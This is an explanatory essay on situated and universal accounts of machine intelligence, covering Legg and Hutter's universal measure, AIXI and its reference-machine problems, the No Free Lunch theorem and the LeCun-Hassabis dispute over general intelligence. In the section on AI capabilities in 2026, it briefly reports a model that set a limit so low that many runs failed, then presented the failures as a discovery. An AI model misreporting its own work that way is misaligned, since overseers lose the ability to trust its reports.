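# Situated and universal accounts of machine intelligence, and what they imply for claims of general intelligence

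## What "situated", "universal" and "general" mean when said of machine intelligence

Researchers and philosophers describe machine intelligence in two broad ways. Universal accounts treat it as an abstract quantity that any agent can have more or less of, whatever its body, history or surroundings, so a person, a dog and a chess program can all be placed on a single scale. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known universal account, a measure of an agent's performance over all computable environments. Situated accounts hold that intelligent action and knowledge depend on particular circumstances, so a description that leaves those out is incomplete. The word "situated" became common largely through the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied people struggling with a photocopier, and Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from some particular position.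 Both accounts bear on the claim that an AI system has, or soon will have, general intelligence.

### Agents, environments and language models

Legg and Hutter explain their terms with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is an action, seeing how the coins land is an observation, and the payout of a dollar or nothing is the reward. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and the other two outcomes a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are loaded, a different guess may be best, and a good player will work that out after some rounds.

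Formally, the agent is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The environment is a rule that takes the same history and assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies what the agent is made of, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Legg and Hutter remark of the agent and environment that the framework "only describes their roles". Rewards take the place of instructions. The tester can't assume that an arbitrary machine understands commands, so the tester builds the goal into the environment, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way, which makes the framework attractive for the universal account. It also means that the formula can represent a whole hospital as a single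 symbol, which worries the situated critic.

Most current disputes concern large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next word across a large body of text and then adapt to narrower work such as summarising documents or writing code. A language-model agent is such a model in a loop with tools. The model issues an action, the software around it, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model issues the next action. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with human test-takers.

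*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives an example of all three. Frieder's agents play unfamiliar computer games from the benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The games are turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid, and the player receives neither the rules nor the aim. The agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the network on the test games, so whatever an agent learns about a game is stored in its files and in the text it is currently processing.

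### A situated system need not have a body

Being situated is different from having a body. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a Santa Fe Institute workshop at which the computer scientist Nick Cheney used "embodiment" for the physical properties of an agent's body and "situatedness" for the role of its continuing exchange with its surroundings. A soft robot hand illustrates embodiment because it moulds itself to whatever it grips, so a programmer does not have to control every finger. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It calls an agent situated if the agent can behave appropriately, given its goals, in an environment that constrains what it senses and does. It calls any artificial agent of that kind a "bot", and only the physical ones robots.

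Software can therefore be situated, and its circumstances can matter a great deal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark at its maximum reasoning setting with a plain harness, which carried forward only the notes the model selected. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did poorly on the benchmark's small puzzles although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its scores tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings that likewise preserved its reasoning and condensed its history.

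Neither model was given a body. It is less clear whether the results favour the situated account, because a defender of the universal account can reply that the agent is the model together with its harness, so there were two agents and there should be two scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recommends evaluating systems this way, as wholes that include their tools. The paper admits the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

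### Three claims that the word "general" covers

The widest claim is ability across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they extend that range to every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, which they think is as wide as is useful. Environments outside it have no finite description, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Because there are infinitely many computable environments, no measure can count them all equally, and Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight. Generality in this sense has no special connection with people, since an agent could earn much of its score in environments that no human would meet or understand.

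Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means broad ability across the tasks that people do or can learn, which is narrower than universal ability. We can call this "human-range generality". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides it into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed. Burnell and colleagues also use ten areas, though different ones, and propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They consider only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Such breadth comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), replace the split between narrow and general systems with five levels, the top two being mastery of most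 human cognitive domains and mastery of all of them.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) focuses on a different ability, learning new tasks quickly. Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. For example, a lookup table could respond to each new situation by finding the nearest stored one and repeating the stored action. With enough stored situations, it could play any given video game well, but it would be useless at a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Scores on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depend on how many moves a player needs when first playing a game.

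One of these claims can be true of a system when the others are false. Legg and Hutter raise the old question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly but the adult can do far more. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions by breadth of task because a large enough collection of narrow programs could come close to covering the human range without being able to learn anything further. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that under definitions by speed of learning, the test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. And people, who set the standard for human-range generality, might do badly over all computable environments. Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun have argued in public over whether human intelligence is general at all, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable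 Intelligence* (2026) denies that it is. A high score on an exam for educated adults is thus some evidence of human-range generality, weak evidence of quick learning, and hardly any evidence about the universal measure.

### Three ways for a system's knowledge to be partial

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the notes and scans that staff upload, suggests diagnoses and draws up the staff rota. It cannot see the patient, so if a nurse notices grey skin and a tremor, the assistant won't know unless the nurse types this in. We can call this partial access, meaning that a system senses, or is told, only some of what is happening around it. Every agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has partial access to some degree, because it does not know which environment it faces and has only past observations to go on. The player of the coin game, for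 example, sees the tosses but not the coin's bias. An agent can sometimes improve its access by acting. The assistant could ask the nurse a question, and ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test this sort of exploration.

The same assistant learned mostly from English texts. Its expectations about how patients describe pain, what they eat and which relative speaks for them depend on who wrote those texts and why. This gives it a partial viewpoint, which adding a camera over the bed would not correct, because the assistant would interpret the images using the same expectations. At the Santa Fe workshop, the computer scientist Percy Liang discussed a well-known example, the racial and gender stereotypes that language models pick up from their training data. Measures of intelligence can also reflect a particular viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues include English punctuation and spelling among the abilities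 an AGI needs, and one of their sample questions about culture asks who the president of the United States is. A well-educated adult who had never studied English would lose marks.

Suppose, finally, that the assistant reads scans better than it schedules staff. It then has partial ability, which researchers often call a "jagged" profile. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, and its overall score was 57%. The assistant's weakness at scheduling need not come from missing information, since it might have every shift request and still produce a bad rota.

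Limited access, a particular viewpoint and partial ability are easy to confuse in practice. If the assistant misses a diagnosis, perhaps nobody typed in the decisive sign, or the textbooks described that sign only as it appears on pale skin, or the assistant had every fact it needed and reasoned badly. These faults have different remedies and different implications for claims of general intelligence. Human doctors also have limited access and a particular viewpoint, so neither limitation alone can disqualify a machine from human-range generality. Partial ability can count against a claim of human-range generality, because that claim is about breadth of ability.

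### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The best systems now do expert work on many kinds of computer task but still fall short of doing whole jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a games console. Without public instructions, the model worked out how to control the device and wrote six games for it. Told to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, if a team of MBA students had written it. It also built a website about a literature course that was accurate but joyless, and did not detect this flaw. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, on a definition that excludes physical work and dealing with other people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks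 from the work of their research group, Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could return no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Models do better at games with fixed rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that on ARC-AGI-3, where leading systems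 scored below 1% in March, GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a harness suited to it.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Holders of the two accounts could accept every result in that paragraph and still describe the systems differently. Millhouse and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about two species of frog with the same brain circuit, which sends a signal when a small dark patch moves across the field of view. One species lives among flies and the other among ants. An observer who recorded only the circuits' inputs and outputs could not tell them apart, yet the signal means "fly" in one frog and "ant" in the other, and on a widely held view nothing inside either frog determines which. Holders of both accounts will predict the same flick of the tongue, but a holder of the universal account will describe the frogs as one agent in two environments, while a holder of the situated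 account will say that this description leaves out what each frog knows.

Much of the argument at the Santa Fe workshop was of this kind. Nobody there denied that interaction with the surroundings plays a part in at least some thinking, but the participants disagreed about whether that interaction is part of cognition or acts on it from outside. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that it acts from outside, citing patients who remain conscious and keep thinking while a drug paralyses them. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi replied that such exceptional cases don't settle whether a thought gets its content partly from the world around the thinker.

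Some disagreements do concern how systems behave. If an abstract description omits something that affects what a system will do next, it will lead to wrong predictions, which experiments can expose. Three questions depend on how often this happens and how much it matters.

Partial access looks like the easiest aspect of partial knowledge for abstract models to capture, since the coin player already works from observations alone. It is harder to see where a viewpoint would enter the mathematics, or how to model an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about.

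Whether the situated critique counts against claims of general intelligence may depend on the sense of "general". People depend on their circumstances too, so proof that a machine does would not refute a claim that it matches the human range. It would be a reason to distrust scores from one setting as a guide to performance in another. ARC Prize itself declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI after the near-perfect result, arguing that games with fixed mechanics and closed goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

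Supporters of the critique do not agree on a replacement account of machine cognition. Some take living organisms as the model of a real agent, some class language models with writing and libraries as technologies for passing on culture, and others look for intelligence in groups of people and machines more than in any single system.

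## The universal account: one measure of intelligence for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter wanted to place people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale, but no existing test could do this. An IQ score measures a person relative to a group of other people, so it has no clear meaning for a machine that performs orders of magnitude better or worse than everyone in the group. Animal tests tend to reflect the senses and motives of the people who devise them. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a psychologist who tests them with pictures may wrongly conclude that they are stupid.

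Any fixed list of tasks can also be gamed, because a collection of narrow routines could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter compare this with the problem of defining a random sequence. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, because for any particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They accept that they can check for this only imperfectly. Legg and Hutter likewise define intelligence over every computable environment first and leave practical approximations for later.

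The best argument for an abstract measure is that its definition mentions no species, sense organ or school subject, and nobody can train for the test because it contains everything. The measure also has a maximum, so theorists can ask what the best possible agent would do and treat its performance as an upper limit for all other agents.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

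Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is a single environment, and the sum runs over all the computable ones. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment can dominate the sum by offering larger rewards. The cap also means they don't have to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds but behind after 1,000. A discount rate would settle which of them is better, but someone would have to choose the rate. With the cap, each environment determines how its own rewards are spread over time.

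K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition has to fix one, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

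The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. The weights similarly reward an agent, on average, for acting on the simple explanation.

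The bet on simplicity can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the answer is yes and pockets it if the answer is no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but on the thirteenth yes the man shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived. The formula is still meant to give the sensible player a higher score, because environments with a hidden exception take longer to describe than those without one.

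The formula gives a plausible ranking of simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because Deep Blue can only play chess. That learner ranks below one that remembers two steps back, which ranks below one that also plans two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might outscore us.

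### AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale

Hutter had defined the best possible agent, AIXI, before the measure existed. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI therefore ranks first because of how they built the scale, and its rank is not independent evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

AIXI starts from a mixture of environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the mixture as

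ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(percepts | actions)

where a percept is an observation together with a reward, ν is a possible environment and w(ν) is the probability that the agent gives it in advance. For AIXI that probability is 2^(−K(ν)), the same weight as in the measure. The mixture is a single forecast that averages the forecasts of every computable environment.

As the history h of actions and percepts grows, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The new weight of an environment is w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h), so environments in which the history was likely gain weight, and those in which it was impossible drop to zero. For each available action, AIXI then calculates the future reward it can expect if it takes that action and chooses optimally afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

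In a simplified version of the coin game, invented for illustration, the agent considers only two hypotheses, that both coins are fair or that both always land heads. Suppose the second takes three more bits to describe, so the agent starts with odds of eight to one in favour of fair coins. Guessing one head is then worth 44 cents on average, and guessing two is worth 33 cents. The agent guesses one, and both coins land heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and the trick coins do it every time, so the odds fall to two to one. Guessing two heads is now worth 50 cents on average and guessing one is worth 33 cents, so the agent switches to guessing two.

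The player in that game sees the coins whatever they guess, so there is no reason to plan. In other environments, an agent may have to give up some reward now to get more later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for a turn of rest. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, but AIXI does because it compares whole futures. For the same reason, it explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, without a separate rule for curiosity.

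The universal account treats partial access as uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, so an ideal agent needs no special provision for missing facts. Suppose the hospital assistant's notes fit both a patient who is recovering well and a patient with a tremor that nobody has recorded. An ideal agent would consider both possibilities, weight them by simplicity and by fit with the notes, and ask the nurse if the answer was likely to be worth the trouble.

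Representing the uncertainty does not remove it, however. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a learner that must label the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. The learner always adopts the simplest rule that fits what it has seen. If it sees only the labels of the first eight strings, which are all 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and be wrong about the other eight. If it saw a random selection instead, it would very likely find the right rule. A preference for simplicity is therefore of little use to a system that sees only a biased sample and cannot choose what else to observe.

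Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing predictions after a while, and no general method can exclude them in advance, so the probabilities of what happens next can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two readings of this shortfall. On the first, it is the agent's chance of dying. In one of their examples, an action gives double the reward but ends the interaction half the time, and always taking it is worth 2/3, while always taking the safe action is worth 1. On the second reading, the shortfall represents total ignorance, and the agent works with a family of probability distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. The framework can thus represent ignorance of the probabilities as well as of the facts, though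 its proponents have not settled which reading is right.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, the calculation over all possible futures would be infeasible. Because AIXI is incomputable, it also falls outside the class of environments it reasons about. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's initial choices in a lookup table. Chollet would deny that such a table was intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that it is, because they care about whether a machine can succeed in a huge range of environments, however inefficiently it works.

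### How Google DeepMind uses the measure

The measure has returned to prominence through a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026, co-written by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an example of such a group, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Both definitions compare machines with people, while the universal measure provides the scale on which both levels lie, with AIXI at the top.

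Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal", and they set no numerical threshold for AGI or ASI. Their purpose is to indicate what happens as we judge systems on larger and larger classes of tasks, and a continuous scale with a known upper limit is enough for that. They compare the gap between this theory and practical AI to the gap between thermodynamics and a working engine.

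They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training method, and a fair comparison with a trained model requires giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, the language model might win on a particular set of benchmarks, because a specialised algorithm can beat AIXI on the tasks that suit it. AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable tasks.

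This limits what the measure can contribute to claims about human-range generality. Someone might object that most computable environments interest nobody, and propose counting only tasks of current or future human interest. Genewein and colleagues reply that such a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer version would keep every environment but give more weight to those that matter to people. Either way, someone has to choose which tasks matter, which the original formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

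Genewein and colleagues see a connection between the theory and current systems. A language model learns to predict text, a good predictor is also a good compressor, and a compressor that improved without limit would approach the predictive half of AIXI. Planning and search would supply the other half. On this view, nothing in the theory obviously prevents present methods from going well beyond the human level. They call the argument neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still struggle with continual learning and robust planning.

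### Whether the measure is neutral

Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The remaining parameter is the choice of reference machine, and much can depend on it. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents.

| | Score in A | Score in B | Total if A has complexity 2 and B has 5 | Total if A has complexity 5 and B has 2 |
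|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

In the first language, A has a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 1/32, so Agent 1's total is 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or 0.231, more than double Agent 2's. In the second language, the complexities of A and B are swapped, and Agent 2 leads by the same margin. The agents and environments behave exactly as before, and only the language in which we measure description length has changed.

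The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other by using a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes c bits, switching languages can add at most c bits to the complexity of any object. For a file of a million bits, a difference of a few hundred bits is negligible. The theorem also limits how much the choice of language affects prediction. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI builds, makes a number of mistakes on a computable sequence that is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the language therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed number of mistakes, which is negligible over a long enough sequence.

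The measure, however, uses complexity as an exponent, so changing an environment's complexity by a fixed number of bits changes its weight by a fixed factor. In the example, each complexity changed by three bits, which multiplied one weight by eight, divided the other by eight, and reversed the ranking. A 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. The invariance theorem guarantees that no environment's weight will change by more than some fixed factor, but not that agents will keep their order, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007.

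The problem is worst for short programs, which largely determine an agent's score. Samuel Alexander observes in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. Bill Hibbard goes further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). For any single environment, there is a reference machine for which an agent's performance in that environment determines its whole score, to within an arbitrarily small error.

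The choice of reference machine is therefore one way a viewpoint can enter the measure. A language with a built-in command for the rules of chess would make chess a simple environment, and a language designed by people for human purposes will probably allow short descriptions of human concerns. Genewein and colleagues suggest such a choice as a softer way to favour relevant tasks. They add that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that the remedy may be to train a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That may well be good engineering, but it depends on someone's judgement of which sources are interesting.

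### Bad priors, and the replies

Leike and Hutter found a more serious problem than a reversed ranking. They show that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI itself behave absurdly, and that this behavior may persist no matter how much experience AIXI gains. In their abstract, they describe the results as "entirely negative", which is striking because Hutter invented AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and an environment built around that policy. The environment behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture would predict while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this zero-reward state hell. One can choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI initially assigns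 it a very high probability. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would have seen if hell did not exist, so no observation ever counts as evidence against the threat.

Suppose the prior has a threshold of 0.01. AIXI is then about 99% sure that disobeying leads to hell, and the most it can expect from disobeying is 0.01/1.01, slightly below the threshold. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Suppose also that the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and that the dogma is a policy that gets every third digit right. AIXI will get only a third of the digits right forever, whereas random guessing would get about half right.

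A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The reference machine scrambles the agent's actions so that every policy looks equally good, and AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

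These results carry over to the measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is measured with a different machine. For any particular AIXI, there is also an environment that sends it to hell for its actual first move and rewards every other first move with 1 for ever. If the measure uses a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, that AIXI scores almost zero, and agents that open differently score almost 1. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score close to the top of the scale, including the policy of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. An older proof shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, but this does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. Every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any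 agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

One reply is that such machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural, and the machine behind the indifference prior looks unnatural because it has no programs shorter than the agent's whole lifetime. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tried BF, a simple and more ordinary machine. They turned the definition into a working test by sampling random programs from BF. The test gave sensible results, which did not change qualitatively when they made small modifications to the machine. BF was the first machine they had tried, which gave them hope that it was not special, but they acknowledged that it was a single data point.

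It has proved hard to say in general what makes a machine natural. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting its complexity, and Hibbard mentions choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. Another proposal requires short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that such a rule would exclude elaborate dogmas more reliably than crude ones. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one, and the translator in the other direction need not be long either if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". The mathematician Markus Müller tried ranking each machine by how easily the others can simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution.

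A different reply is that much of the theory survives. Whatever its prior, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never learn how well it would have done otherwise. The choice of machine can therefore undermine action but not prediction, because a predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about its next reward as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", and such an agent will predict sequences well even under a dogmatic prior.

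Other researchers change the agent. If the underlying fault is too little exploration, the agent can explore more than AIXI would. Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible with any reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal, because BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to believe are very harmful or dangerous. Kim and Lee later defined an agent that learns to predict its own future rewards and acts at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that, unlike AIXI, it is guaranteed to eventually come within any chosen margin of optimal performance, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own rewards. Earlier work showed that no agent that always acts predictably can achieve this for margins below a quarter.

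However, guarantees about an agent's eventual performance have a serious weakness, because they compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent that has blundered into an inescapable trap counts as performing perfectly once it does the best it can there, which would be an unacceptable standard in a hospital, for example.

The replies make it reasonable to expect sensible results from a sensible machine, which is enough for Genewein and colleagues' loose use of the score. But the replies do not restore the stronger claim that the measure favours no agent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that practical tests will also be biased, because nobody can list every combination of environment and task, so any actual test has to use a sample. Chen also objects that definitions of this kind are too broad, citing tardigrades,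 which survive extreme cold, and viruses that infect many species. This objection is weaker, because the formula rewards success across all computable environments, and a tardigrade would fail at the coin game.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Critics have sometimes claimed that the No Free Lunch theorem makes a universal measure impossible in principle, and Goldfeder and co-authors draw on the theorem in their case for specialised AI. Lattimore and Hutter state one of its several versions, for classification, the task of attaching labels to items.

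A problem is any function that gives each item in a finite set X a label from a finite set Y. The learner sees the correct labels for some of the items and must guess the rest, and its loss is the proportion of guesses that are wrong. If every function from X to Y is equally probable, then every learner has the same expected loss as random guessing, (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. This is a half with two labels and nine-tenths with ten.

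The proof rests on the observation that, when all labellings are equally probable, the labels a learner has seen give no information about those it has not. Suppose there are three photographs, each either "cat" or "dog", and the learner has seen the labels of two. Of the eight possible ways to label all three, two match what it has seen. One makes the third photograph a cat and the other makes it a dog, and they are equally probable.

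The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all problems are equally probable. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that the theorem does not apply to the universal measure, which weights environments by simplicity instead. They allowed that a more general theorem might someday set an upper limit on the scores of computable agents, but knew of none.

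The defence is sound but limited. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if problems come with probabilities that favour simplicity, some learner does beat random guessing. They call the result "extremely weak" because it does not show by how much. They also note that unequal probabilities are not enough, since under some of them all learners still do equally well. A learner can gain only if the probabilities favour some kind of pattern and the learner favours it too.

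Another version of the theorem does not average over problems. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly although another learner would do perfectly. This holds however we weight the problems, and it applies to AIXI too. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI earns the most reward on average, under its own weights, but not in every environment.

The theorem does show that a learner cannot know what to expect next from observations alone. It must also make some assumption, which in the universal account is that simple environments are more probable. Whether this assumption suits our world is an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested it on real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If labels came from the theorem's uniform distribution, almost no set of them would compress. They used trained neural networks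 to compress the labels of standard image collections and of tables from several fields, and most sets of labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks still learned, although the images had no visual structure. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple continuations of a sequence.

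These findings support a general preference for simplicity, and they help explain why one kind of network now does work that once needed many specialised programs. The data came from collections that people thought worth making, so the findings are better evidence about problems that interest people than about all computable environments. They also don't show which reference machine is right, because data with this much structure compresses well in many languages.

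## Is human intelligence general? The dispute over AGI definitions

The universal measure covers every computable environment, and no person could do well in all of them. If general intelligence had to be universal, people would lack it, and so would a machine that matched them. Most researchers who talk about AGI avoid this conclusion by holding that intelligence can be general without being universal, just as a general hospital treats a wide range of illnesses but does not treat animals. In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether this position makes sense.

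### LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks the term just means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because playing well requires searching widely through possible moves, and we have too little memory for that. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris, where LeCun made the same point and said it was why Meta preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

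Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, which is the practical lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem. But he called brains "extremely general", drawing on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can run any program any other can run. Hassabis argued that the architecture of a general system can likewise learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered both human brains and foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems, to be approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved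 for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is not enough to support his claim that human intelligence is general. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to write the program. A learner has to find the program from experience, which is much harder than running it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises a related problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the other machine does. If intelligence includes acting quickly enough, the universal machine may be much less intelligent than the machine it simulates.

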